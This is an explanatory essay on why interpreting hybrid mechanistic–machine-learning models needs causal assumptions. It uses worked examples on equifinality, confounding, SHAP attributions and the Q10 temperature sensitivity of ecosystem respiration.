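# Why interpreting machine-learning models needs causal assumptions: equifinality and spurious links in hybrid models

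## Hybrid models, equifinality and causal graphs

A hybrid model combines a scientific equation with a flexible learner, usually a neural network, which is a large function that a computer adjusts until its outputs match a set of examples. The equation (the physical part) expresses what scientists already know about a system, and the learner (the neural part) fills in what they do not. Researchers build hybrid models of rivers, forests, chemical reactors and human bodies. Many hope not only to forecast but also to interpret the numbers in the equation as facts about the world, such as how strongly a forest's respiration responds to warming. That interpretation is a claim about cause and effect, which a good fit to the data does not justify by itself.

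*From Hybrid Mechanistic–Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2026) gives the simple example of a bioreactor, a vessel in which cells grow. Conservation of mass and the chemistry of the reactions fix most of the equations. Nobody has an equally firm formula for how fast the cells grow at a given concentration and temperature, so a neural network learns the growth rate from data and passes it to the equations. Engineers were already combining neural networks with first principles by 1992.

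Researchers combine physical models with machine learning because each has weaknesses. Physical models simplify or omit processes that scientists cannot yet describe or that take too much computation, such as cloud feedback in climate models. Machine learning can fit almost anything, but Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Hybrid Modeling with Double Machine Learning* that it often fails outside the conditions of its training data and can violate conservation laws. Samadi and Schuppert expect a hybrid to keep the physical model's interpretability, low data requirements and ability to extrapolate. Reichstein, Baghirov and Jung (2024) add that a hybrid may also infer variables that no instrument measures.

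Cohrs and colleagues work with hybrid models of this form:

Y = θ(X) · f(T) + g(X, W)

Y is the outcome, such as a flow of carbon dioxide. T is the treatment, meaning the input whose effect is in question, which in Earth science is often temperature or light. The function f is a known formula, θ is the physical parameter that gives the strength of the effect, and g is a neural network that takes in other measurements, X and W. Researchers usually fit such models end-to-end, using gradient descent to adjust θ and the network's weights together in many small steps that reduce a single prediction error. This procedure treats θ like any of the network's weights, although θ is the only parameter they plan to interpret.

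Interpreting θ means making a claim about a change. If θ equals 3, then raising f(T) by one unit while holding X and W fixed would raise Y by 3. This differs from a statement about what Y tends to be when T is high. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026) illustrates the difference with a drug and blood pressure. The first question is what pressure to expect in patients who take the drug, and the second is what pressure the same patients would have if doctors gave it to them. People who take such a drug mostly had high pressure to begin with, so the first figure can be high even if the drug works. Statisticians write the first as P(Y | X = x) and the second as P(Y | do(X = x)), where "do" means that someone sets X from outside and leaves every other mechanism alone. A modeller can check an answer to the first question against held-out data of the same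 kind, but cannot check an answer to the second this way.

### Many models that fit one set of data

Equifinality means that several models or parameter settings describe the available data about equally well. Geomorphologists, who study landforms, had long used the term to mean that quite different histories can produce similar landforms. The hydrologist Keith Beven brought it into his field in 1975, according to *Equifinality and Flux Mapping* (Khatami, Peel and colleagues, 2019), and in 1993 made it the basis of a way of judging models. He did so largely because modellers who tried many parameter sets in a river or soil model kept finding good fits scattered widely, far from the best one.

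In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, Beven (2005) admitted that colleagues disliked the idea of equifinality, since science is supposed to work towards one correct description. He wrote that one can always avoid equifinality by searching only for the optimum. But the optimum may change with the next batch of calibration data, and the best available model may still be unacceptable. He proposed keeping every acceptable model, an approach others have since applied to hybrid models of evaporation.

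Some equifinality is absolute. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it to one value, and hybrid models easily contain parameters that fail this test. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, give the example of a substance that promotes its own production and also decays:

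dX/dt = f(X) − d·X

A network learns the production function f, and the decay rate d is the physical parameter. Suppose the true rate is 1 but a modeller sets it to 3. Adding 2X to the learned function cancels the change. X then follows exactly the same course from any starting amount, so even unlimited perfect measurements could not distinguish the two rates. Loman and colleagues proved that the same thing happens whenever an equation for one variable adds an unknown function of that variable to a known term with an unknown parameter. The model is then equivalent to a network with no physics in it, and the hybrid form "contributes no mechanistic knowledge at all". *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) describes the general risk that a parameter identifiable in the scientific model alone can stop being identifiable once a sufficiently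 flexible network is added.

A shortage of data looks similar but is much easier to fix. If f were known exactly and a laboratory had twenty noisy measurements, several decay rates would fit, and more measurements would narrow the range. In other cases the laboratory needs a different kind of data. Van Aalst and colleagues mention rate laws for chemical reactions that agree at low concentrations and differ only near saturation. More measurements at low concentration would not distinguish these laws, but a few at high concentration could.

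Beven's term "equifinality" also covers models with different structures, and fits that are only about as good as one another. Beven (2012), in *Causal models as multiple working hypotheses about environmental processes*, argued that even a "perfect" causal model would be subject to equifinality, because in practice modellers drive it with faulty rainfall records and compare it with faulty river measurements. Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, note that in hybrid models one component can make up for a deficit in another, and that observations may constrain only a few totals out of a much larger internal state. The remedy for equifinality therefore depends on which of these causes lies behind it.

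### Causal graphs

Even where the data favour one value of θ, that value may not be the effect of T. To reason about this problem, researchers draw a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables they assume directly affect which others. Massmann, Gentine and Runge (2021), in *Causal inference for process understanding in Earth sciences*, stress that anyone who knows the physics can draw one without mathematics, and that the missing arrows are often its strongest assumptions. Each graph represents a structural causal model, which has one equation per variable. Each equation takes as inputs the variables whose arrows point to that variable.

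In their example, aerosols (fine particles in the air) help clouds form, and both aerosols and clouds reflect sunlight. In simulated data, cloudy days got 158 watts per square metre less sunlight than clear days, but clouds themselves accounted for only 68 of the 158. The rest came from aerosols, which tend to be thicker on cloudy days. Aerosol is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment (clouds) and the outcome (sunlight). The part of the association it produces is a spurious link, one that does not come from clouds affecting sunlight.

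The arithmetic is easier to follow in a case small enough to do by hand. Let Z be a confounder with variance 1, and let

T = Z + noise
Y = T + 2Z + noise

where both noises are independent and have variance 1. By construction, raising T by one unit raises Y by 1. Now regress Y on T alone. The slope is the covariance of T and Y divided by the variance of T. The variance of T is 1 + 1 = 2. The covariance is the variance of T plus twice the covariance of T and Z, which makes 2 + 2 = 4. The slope is therefore 4/2 = 2, double the true effect. When T is one unit higher, Z is on average half a unit higher, and that half unit adds another 1 to Y. Put Z into the regression as well and the slope on T returns to 1.

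However, someone who has only T and wants to forecast Y will predict better with a slope of 2, which leaves an error variance of 3, than with the true effect, which leaves 5. Any method that picks its parameters by prediction error will therefore settle on 2, and more data will only make that estimate more precise.

Reversing the arrow between Z and T changes the right answer. Let T have variance 2, let Z = T/2 + noise of variance ½, and leave the equation for Y as it was. If all the noise is normally distributed, T, Z and Y have exactly the same joint distribution as before, so no analysis of such data can tell the two systems apart. But Z is now a mediator, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. The total effect of T, counting every route, is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, while the direct effect, with Z held fixed, is 1. The regression without Z, which was wrong for the first system,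 correctly gives the total effect in the second. An experiment could tell the systems apart, because changing T by hand changes Z only in the second. Without an experiment, a scientist has to know or assume which way the arrow points.

Controlling for every variable is not safe, because some may be colliders. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and controlling for it creates an association between them. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the standard example of two unrelated diseases, either of which is enough to put a person in hospital. Among hospital patients, having one makes the other less likely. A good fit does not rule out this error. When van Aalst and colleagues simulated a drug that lowers blood pressure, the set of inputs that included a collider fitted best, but the hybrid model built on it predicted that a higher dose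 would raise the pressure.

Confounding and equifinality can also occur in the same model. Suppose Z is measured in the first system and the model is Y = θT + g(T, Z), with a network for g. The network can learn (1 − θ)T + 2Z, so every value of θ fits perfectly. The model controls for Z, so the effect of T with Z fixed can still be estimated as 1, but θ no longer represents that effect. If the modeller excludes T from g, θ must be 1. Excluding T is a causal assumption that, with Z fixed, T affects Y only through the term θT.

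### Identification and estimation

An effect is identifiable if the assumptions fix one answer. Estimation is the separate problem of finding that answer from finite data with a given method. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) adds that identification is always relative to a target, a kind of observation and a set of assumptions, so a claim that an effect is identifiable is incomplete unless it specifies all three.

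The small example shows how identification and estimation can each fail without the other. If nobody measured Z, the effect of T is not identified, and a regression on ten thousand rows gives 2 with a standard error of about 0.01, a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If Z is available, the effect is identified, but with 25 rows the standard error is about 0.2. Regularization, which limits a flexible model to keep it from fitting noise, can cause a worse failure of estimation. If it restrains the network so much that the network learns Z instead of 2Z, the parameter on T picks up part of what the network left out and comes to 1.5 instead of 1, even though the graph is correct.

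Causal theorists tend to treat identification and estimation as separate jobs, the first for logic and the second for statistics. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, question that literature's common habit of taking "identifiable" to mean "can be estimated from data". Their objection matters for field measurements, where light and temperature rise and fall together. If T is almost a copy of Z, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 instead of 1, the effect is still identified, but estimating it to within 0.1 takes about a million rows.

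### Does the equation already carry the causal knowledge?

Cohrs and colleagues argue that physical structure alone does not make a hybrid model interpretable. They recommend stating a causal graph, then estimating the effect of interest separately, before the rest of the model, with double machine learning, a technique from econometrics. They describe the aim as "enforcing causal interpretability instead of hoping for it".

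A reasonable objection to causal graphs is that physical equations often already encode causes and effects, so drawing the graph adds little beyond a picture. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, calls many mechanistic models "causal by construction". A force produces an acceleration, a temperature difference drives a flow of heat, and a physicist who knows the mechanism knows what an intervention would do. Beven's 2012 paper likewise treats process models as formal representations of causal relationships. Massmann and colleagues, who favour causal graphs, concede that in many if not most Earth system applications the graph is already known from physics.

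Kalinin limits the claim to models of how a system changes. The gas law PV = nRT has no causal direction, because which quantity is the effect depends on what the experimenter does to the gas. Compressing the gas at a fixed temperature changes its pressure, but if a piston holds the pressure constant, the volume changes instead. Many equilibrium laws are like this.

A further and seemingly more serious objection is that even a fully causal equation covers only the physical part of a hybrid model. Physics may determine how temperature enters the equation without determining which measurements the network should receive, or whether one of them is a confounder, a mediator or a collider. Yet the value of θ depends on that choice, as the examples with Z show. A competent scientist may well choose the inputs with the mechanism in mind, but a reader cannot inspect that knowledge in the published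 equation.

The assumptions can still be wrong after they are written down. Van Aalst and colleagues warn that a wrong constraint can exclude the real structure without any sign of the mistake in the data.

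## A predictive model that credited the wrong variable

A hybrid model can mislead through its equation, its network or the way it divides the prediction between them. A model without physics shows what a spurious link does by itself. Zapata Gonzalez (2026) built a set of such models in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, which concerns managers who use machine learning to decide what to change, for example to cut a factory's energy use.

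Zapata Gonzalez simulated a factory that makes goods in batches. Each batch has a size, a productivity index, a measure of its material, a number of workers (personnel) and an energy consumption. The equations include logarithms, sine waves, products of variables and random noise, and they generated 8,000 batches for training and 8,000 for testing. Because the equations are known, so is the true causal graph. In it, only size and productivity directly affect energy consumption. Size also affects personnel, so it confounds the relationship between personnel and energy. Large batches have many workers and use a lot of energy, but adding a worker to a batch would not change its energy use.

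Zapata Gonzalez then trained six kinds of model to predict energy. Three were opaque: a neural network, random forest and XGBoost, the last two of which combine many decision trees. The other three were transparent by design. Linear regression is a weighted sum of the inputs. A generalized additive model adds up one smooth curve per input, which anyone can plot. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. Each kind came in two versions. The first took all four other variables as inputs, as is usual in machine learning. The second followed the causal graph, so its model of energy took only size and productivity, and separate models predicted productivity and personnel from their own causes.

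After the ordinary test, the models had to predict how much energy the factory would use if every batch had a size of 300. The all-input models received the recorded batches with only the size changed to 300. The graph-based models set the size to 300, recalculated the variables that depend on it, and then predicted energy. The correct answer came from the simulation's equations. The table shows each model's total error as a percentage of total energy use.

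| Model | All inputs: test | All inputs: what-if | Causal graph: test | Causal graph: what-if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | 0.75 | 42.35 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Additive model | 0.22 | 10.22 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Linear regression | 0.74 | 41.47 | 9.50 | 6.19 |
| Random forest | 7.81 | 8.66 | 7.64 | 0.68 |
| XGBoost | 3.43 | 11.50 | 3.55 | 0.74 |
| Neural network | 2.01 | 42.26 | 12.64 | 0.60 |

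The all-input models look sound on the test batches, where symbolic regression was off by less than 1%. But its formula contains productivity and personnel and omits size, so setting the size to 300 cannot change its output. The errors in the study imply that average energy use rises from about 117,000 units to about 162,000 when every batch has a size of 300, while the formula's average prediction would have stayed near 117,000. The test scores also didn't indicate which model would fail, since the random forest had the worst test score of the all-input models and the best what-if score.

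The symbolic formula and the additive model's curves were easy to inspect, and both correctly showed that personnel affected the prediction, but this was a misleading guide to how the factory worked. Lipton (2016) had already warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* against taking the weights of simple models at face value, because they depend on which other inputs the model includes. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

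The what-if test failed because the all-input models attributed an effect to personnel that it does not have, and because the test kept personnel at its recorded value while the batch size changed. A small batch with a handful of workers became a batch of 300 with the same handful, a combination that the training data almost certainly did not contain. If the test had also updated the number of workers, the symbolic formula's prediction might have been much closer, because personnel would have reflected the new size. But the formula would still have predicted that adding two workers per batch changes energy use, when the true change is zero.

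With the graph in place, symbolic regression recovered nearly all the terms of the true equations, though with different coefficients, and the additive model's curves became simpler. Part of the improvement was built in, because Zapata Gonzalez removed personnel from the energy models using a graph known to be correct. Using the graph also raised errors on the test batches, from 0.74% to 9.5% for linear regression and from 2.0% to 12.6% for the neural network. Linear regression presumably did worse because personnel had been helping it approximate a curved effect of size. On four further simulated benchmarks, the graph-based models had what-if errors of 104% to 109%, against 112% to 116% for the others. Knowing the graph helped there, but the predictions were still worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 100%.

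### Why prediction error favours stand-ins

Any variable that correlates with the outcome can reduce prediction error, even if it is not a cause. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrate this with the weather. Today's weather affects tomorrow's, but suppose the only available input is whether the ground is wet. Wet ground is a useful predictor of rain tomorrow because it indicates today's weather. Wetting the ground would not bring rain, but the model's weight on wet ground looks the same as a weight on a cause.

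In the factory the true cause was available, since size was among the inputs. The effect was therefore identifiable, and a flexible enough learner with unlimited data would have dropped personnel. The trouble is that correlated inputs can trade weight at little or no cost in fit. Take the extreme case in which size and personnel, put on the same scale, are exact copies of one another, and energy equals size. Then every model of the form

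prediction = w · size + (1 − w) · personnel

fits perfectly. If the training procedure also penalises the sum of the squared weights, a common form of regularization, it will choose w = ½, because w² + (1 − w)² is smallest there. A procedure that prefers few inputs will choose w = 0 or w = 1 and has no reason to prefer either. Now raise size by one unit and hold personnel still. The prediction rises by w, which can be anything from nothing to the full effect, although the models agree on every recorded batch. Real inputs are rarely exact copies, but they need not be. If the two had a correlation of 0.99, a model using personnel alone would leave only about 2% of the variation in energy unexplained, which a search for short formulas may well accept.

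The documentation of SHAP, a popular tool for explaining predictions, contains a business example of the same problem. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated customers who may or may not renew a subscription, and trained XGBoost on eight inputs. Advertising had no effect on renewal in the simulation, but the company advertised more to heavy users and to customers with a recent upgrade. Heavy use and recent upgrades do raise renewals, and the model used advertising as a single proxy for both, so an analyst would have concluded that advertising works.

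Customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, because people who need a product both use it enough to complain and keep paying for it. Need was not among the inputs, so the model could not separate the effect of need from that of bug reports, however it distributed the weight. More data on the same inputs would not have fixed this. The model's estimate for the state of the economy was about right, because the economy varied independently of everything else. Dillon and colleagues warn that such independent variation rarely occurs naturally.

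A linear model can predict accurately and still give weight to variables that do not cause the target. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) simulated a target with five related inputs and fitted a linear model that explained 94% of the variation. All five weights were between 0.32 and 0.35 in absolute value, yet three of the inputs did not cause the target. A predictive model may use the target's causes, its effects, and variables that help to reconstruct something unmeasured, and the weights do not distinguish among them.

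### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP values are the best-known form of feature attribution, which means giving each input a share of the credit for a prediction. They rest on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payout. One starts from the average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time, and records how much each one moves the prediction. Because the result depends on the order, one averages over all orders. For an input j among n inputs, the value is

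φ(j) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( E[Y | j, S] − E[Y | S] )

where S runs over every set of the other inputs, and E[Y | S] is the expected outcome given the inputs in S.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how this arithmetic can mislead with only two inputs and no confounder. A doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast averages 60 grams. For a patient who ate 100 grams and has a glucose reading of 135, the reading alone raises the probability of diabetes from 15% to about 37%. Adding breakfast lowers it to 0.3%, because a meal that large explains the reading. If breakfast is added first, the probability stays at 15%, and the reading then lowers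 it to 0.3%. Averaging the two orders gives glucose a credit of about +4 percentage points and breakfast about −18.

This is a correct account of the prediction, but if it is read as a causal claim, it means that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Glucose is a collider, so taking it into account links breakfast with diabetes, much as looking only at hospital patients linked two unrelated diseases. Martin and Haufe replace the observed values of the other inputs with interventions on them, which removes the credit given to breakfast but requires the causal graph.

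Versions of SHAP also differ in how they treat correlated inputs. Some vary each input independently of the rest and give no credit to an input the model does not use. Others account for the correlations and may credit an unused input because it carries information about one the model uses. Molnar, König and colleagues describe the first kind as true to the model and the second as informative about associations in the data. Neither kind measures the real-world effect of changing a variable.

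In the factory study, the SHAP values of the all-input XGBoost model ranked size first, productivity second and personnel third, and all three appeared to raise energy use. Two of the three were real causes, which makes the list more likely to mislead readers than an absurd one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists three kinds of statement of this sort from published applied papers, including the claim that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution value. It finds that no standard attribution method supports any of them without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose.

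### When a stand-in is good enough

Non-causal inputs can still be useful. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both, so the link between them is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is dependable enough that someone could predict the tide reasonably well from the brightness of the night. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 defined the term causally. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that a correlation fails to carry over to new data. This fault is separate from being non-causal, and a link can have either one without the other.

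In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared models that used every available input with models that used only causes of the target, on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In all 16, the models with every input were more accurate, both in the population they were trained on and in a new one. Many researchers had expected the causal models to do better in a new population, as they should if causes act the same way everywhere. Adding effects of the target also improved predictions. For example, high blood pressure is partly a consequence of diabetes and helps predict who has it.

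To predict deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt had 7,491 inputs but were confident enough to call only five causal. Models using those five predicted less well than models using all the inputs, but so did models using a looser selection of 1,445, which suggests that the number of inputs probably doesn't fully explain the result. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks and found that many of the supposedly causal inputs had the least stable relationships with the target, while the relationships of many others barely changed. They suspect that inputs were mislabelled or confounders went unmeasured. *When Shift Happens*, by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), develops the second possibility. Where a hidden confounder differs between populations, an input that carries information about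 it can improve predictions even if it causes nothing, as wet ground can indicate rain that nobody recorded.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated an outcome linked to one causal input and several non-causal ones. The model with all inputs predicted better when the non-causal links stayed as they were in training, but the model with only the causal input predicted better when those links reversed sign. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal inputs came out ahead only under a strong shift. The disagreement is thus mostly about how often real populations differ that much, which seems to be not very often, judging by the 16 tasks.

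A decision can deliberately produce a strong shift. When a manager fixes every batch at 300, the old relationship between size and personnel no longer holds in the records, even if it had been stable for years. The factory's all-input models can therefore forecast next month's electricity bill well if the factory keeps planning and staffing batches as before, but they are unfit for choosing the batch size. Dillon and colleagues make the same distinction for subscriptions. The finance department can use bug reports to forecast revenue, but the chief of engineering should not add bugs to increase it.

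Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for others. Their death rate in the records was lower because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Using the score to decide who needs urgent care may look like forecasting, but it would change the outcome by withdrawing the treatment that had made the score accurate.

Hybrid models can be used for both prediction and causal interpretation. A model that relies on a variable correlated with the true cause can still predict tomorrow's carbon flux from a forest if the weather is like that of the training years. But researchers who publish θ as the response of respiration to warming need that causal interpretation to be correct.

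## Temperature and respiration: one dataset, many sensitivities

Ecosystem respiration is the carbon dioxide that all the organisms in a place release, from leaves and roots to the microbes that break down dead matter in the soil. It increases with temperature, and scientists often describe the increase with the Q10 model:

R = Rb × Q10^((T − Tref)/10)

R is respiration, T is air temperature and Tref is a fixed reference temperature, here 15 °C. Rb, the base respiration, is the rate at Tref. Q10 is the factor by which respiration grows for each 10 °C of warming, so if Q10 is 2, respiration doubles between 15 and 25 °C. The rule comes from the chemistry of reaction rates, and *A stable hothouse triggered by a tipping mechanism* (2026) applies it to the soils of the whole planet in a simple climate model.

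Q10 matters for climate because soil microbes release so much carbon. They release about five times as much carbon dioxide a year as human activity does, according to *Microbial Functional Genes Help Explain Soil Carbon Sensitivity to Temperature*, and *The Q10 of in situ microbial soil respiration* puts the release at about 60 billion tonnes of carbon. If warming speeds up this release, the extra carbon dioxide causes more warming. If soils warmed by 3 °C and nothing else changed, a Q10 of 1.5 would raise the release by 13%, or about 8 billion tonnes a year, and a Q10 of 2 would raise it by 23%, or about 14 billion. The difference is roughly half of what humans emit each year.

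*Biome-scale temperature sensitivity of ecosystem respiration revealed by atmospheric CO2 observations* compares 29 simulations of North America, which imply Q10 values from 1.5 to 4.9 at 10 °C. Earth system models typically use 2, according to *Microbiome Adaptation Could Amplify Modeled Projections of Global Soil Carbon Loss*, while *Global convergence in the temperature sensitivity of respiration at ecosystem level* (2010) estimated about 1.4 from field measurements.

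There is no firm formula for base respiration (Rb), which changes with the season, water supply and vegetation. In the hybrid model, a neural network calculates Rb from weather data, and training adjusts Q10, a single number, along with the network's weights. The modeller must decide whether to give the network air temperature as an input. There is a good reason to do so: *Large underestimations of warming-induced soil carbon emissions from oversimplistic Q10 indicator* (Moinet, Morán-Rivera et al., 2025) cites ample evidence that Q10 itself changes with temperature, although most publications treat it as constant. A network with temperature as an input could correct the formula wherever a single exponential fails, but it could also do far more than make such corrections.

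### The same predictions from any Q10

Let k stand for (T − 15)/10, the number of 10-degree steps above the reference temperature. For any positive number c,

R = Rb × Q10^k = (Rb × c^k) × (Q10/c)^k

because the two powers of c cancel. Cohrs and colleagues use this identity to show that the model is equifinal. If temperature is among its inputs, a flexible network can learn Rb × c^k instead of Rb, and the trainable parameter then ends up at Q10/c.

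If base respiration at a site is always 3 units, the true Q10 is 1.5, and c is 0.75, then the fitted Q10 is 1.5/0.75 = 2.0.

| Temperature | True base | True factor | True respiration | Fitted base | Fitted factor | Fitted respiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 3 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 15 °C | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 25 °C | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 4.5 |

The predictions are identical at these three temperatures and at all others. But anyone who relied on the fitted Q10 would conclude that 10 °C of warming raises respiration by 100%, when the true increase is 50%. With c = 3, the fitted Q10 would be 0.5, implying that the same warming halves respiration. The fitted Q10 could take any positive value, and more data of the same kind could not rule any of these values out.

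Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log R = log Rb + k × log Q10. This has the form θ · f(T) + g, with log Q10 as θ, so it has the same symmetry as the earlier example, where a network had the treatment among its inputs. As before, the fitted model as a whole can still respond correctly. Raising the temperature from 15 to 25 °C in both the network and the formula multiplies the fitted respiration by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The mistake is to interpret Q10 alone as the response to warming, which is how scientists normally use it.

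Without temperature as an input, the network can no longer learn c^k. If two nights in the same week are at 8 °C and 18 °C, a network whose inputs describe only the season has to give them nearly the same base respiration. The ratio of the warmer night's measurement to the colder night's is then Q10, apart from noise. The estimate of Q10 therefore depends on temperature differences that the season does not explain.

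Leaving temperature out is also a causal assumption. If temperature affected base respiration directly, the fitted Q10 would include at least part of that effect.

### Simulated respiration at Neustift

To measure how far the fitted values stray, Cohrs and colleagues needed data with a known Q10. They started from real weather records of a measuring tower at Neustift in Austria, one of a worldwide network of towers that record the exchange of carbon dioxide between land and air. They used the measured air temperature and the potential radiation, which is the sunlight that the site could receive at most. Averaging the radiation over moving windows of 10 days gave a smooth seasonal curve S, and they also calculated its rate of change, D. Base respiration was then, in effect,

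Rb = 0.0075 × S − 0.00375 × D + 1.04

so it is higher in summer, and for the same sunlight it is higher in autumn than in spring. Cohrs and colleagues multiplied Rb by 1.5^((T − 15)/10) and by a random factor with a standard deviation of 20%. The season is a confounder here, since it affects both temperature and base respiration, but temperature has no effect on base respiration by construction.

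The online tutorial of EasyHybrid, a software package for building hybrid models, uses a noise-free dataset of the same design. In its first record, the temperature is 2.1 °C, base respiration is 1.43 and respiration is 0.84. A model with a Q10 of 2.0 would fit this record equally well with a base respiration of 2.07. The tutorial leaves temperature out of the network's inputs and also restricts Q10 to values between 1 and 4. The restriction alone would not determine Q10, because it allows anything from no temperature response to a fourfold increase in respiration per 10 °C.

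Cohrs and colleagues drew 100 datasets at each of several sample sizes and fitted the hybrid model end-to-end to each one, using a small network with two hidden layers of 16 units. When temperature was a network input, the average Q10 estimate was between 2.1 and 2.3 at every sample size, although the true value was 1.5. The estimates varied widely, and their spread hardly shrank as the datasets grew. Without temperature as an input, the estimates converged on 1.5. Repeating the experiment with true values of 1.25 and 1.75 gave the same pattern. Their recommended staged method, which also leaves temperature out of the network inputs when estimating Q10, converged faster.

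The result is more striking because most of the fits started close to the true value of Q10 and moved away from it. Cohrs and colleagues drew the starting values from a normal distribution centred on the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so most were between 1.3 and 1.7. They attribute the range of results to the starting value, the built-in tendencies of the network and the first steps of gradient descent.

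The upward direction probably has to do with the season. An untrained network gives almost the same base respiration all year, whereas real respiration is much higher in summer, partly because it is warm and partly because base respiration has risen. Training can quickly reproduce most of that difference by increasing a single number, Q10. When the network later learns the seasonal curve, it can also learn a factor that cancels the excess in Q10, so lowering Q10 again would not reduce the prediction error. If this is what happened, equifinality explains why any value of Q10 could fit the data, and confounding between temperature and season explains why the estimates were too high.

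The choice of starting values probably also makes the experiment understate the problem. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true value to start from. EasyHybrid's tutorial begins at 2.0, and another study of the same task began at 0.5. A hundred fits that all begin near 1.5 may end within a limited range, which, as Cohrs and colleagues warn, a researcher could easily mistake for a confidence interval. A simple check is to repeat the fit from starting values that are far apart, such as 0.5, 2 and 4, and see whether the estimates agree. If they don't, the data have not determined Q10. Agreement would be weaker evidence that they have, since all the runs share the same network and training procedure.

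### What restraining the network does

Modellers usually regularize their networks, and Cohrs and colleagues tested two common methods. At each training step, dropout switches off a random share of the network's units (20% in the main experiment), and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. Each method had opposite effects on the two versions of the model.

Without temperature as a network input, the end-to-end fit had been converging on 1.5, but dropout made the estimates worse. They were far too high with small datasets and approached 1.5 only slowly as the data grew. Cohrs and colleagues then tried dropout rates of 5%, 10% and 30% and found that the bias increased with the rate. Weight decay also slowed convergence and left the estimates biased.

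As in the small linear example, the physical parameter picks up part of what a restrained network fails to learn. Suppose that summer is 10 °C warmer than winter, base respiration doubles between the two, and the true Q10 is 1.5. Total respiration then triples. If the network learns only a 1.6-fold rise in base respiration, temperature has to account for the remaining factor of 3/1.6, which implies a Q10 of about 1.9. Comparing warm and cold days within one season still gives 1.5, so the fitted Q10 falls between 1.5 and 1.9.

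When temperature was an input to the network, dropout moved the Q10 estimates closer to 1.5, and their spread now narrowed with more data. Here a Q10 of 2.2 fits only if the network multiplies base respiration by about 0.68 for every 10 °C of warming, to cancel the excess. A regularized network cancels less of the excess, so the predictions rise too steeply with temperature, and training lowers Q10 to correct them. But regularization also flattens the seasonal curve, which pushes Q10 up, as in the first version. The estimate settles where the two effects balance, which depends on the type and strength of the regularization as well as on the data.

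Cohrs and colleagues mention a proof that, for some hybrid models built on differential equations, a regularization term leaves only one solution. That makes the fit repeatable, but the solution need not be the true one. *Physics-constrained neural search for model discrimination and complexity reduction in seed imbibition* (2026) illustrates this with a hybrid model of seeds soaking in water. A seed takes up water and also loses some mass, and both processes can be increased together without changing the seed's modelled mass at any moment. Without a penalty, the size of the mass loss is therefore arbitrary. A penalty on the mass loss selects the solution where it is smallest.

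When the penalty increased from 0.03 to 0.1, the spread in the estimated size of the loss across different training batches fell from 0.7 to 0.3 grams. The estimated start of the loss also changed. Yet the error on test data stayed between 0.164 and 0.166 grams for every penalty up to 0.3. In the paper's words, the penalty "selects the decomposition, not the prediction". Test error would therefore have given a researcher almost no basis for choosing the penalty.

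### Replacing the network with readable curves

If we have to choose among the solutions by some preference, it might as well be one that scientists can defend. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* on the Neustift task, with temperature among the inputs. They replaced the neural network with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which in its simplest form is an additive model like the one in the factory study, with one readable curve per input. A second layer of curves can represent more complicated relationships.

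Fan and colleagues added three penalties to the training. Two favor using few inputs, and the third favors smooth, nearly straight curves. They called the whole method ScIReN and compared it with a neural network without physics and with ordinary hybrid models, in which a neural network produced the base respiration.

The simulation again had a Q10 of 1.5, but with a random factor of 10% instead of 20%. Fan and colleagues removed the hottest fifth of the records from the training data but kept hot records in the test data, so the models had to extrapolate. All the hybrid models started with a Q10 of 0.5. In one version, base respiration was a weighted sum of the seasonal curve and its rate of change, as before. A harder version also included an absolute value, which gives the relationship a sharp bend.

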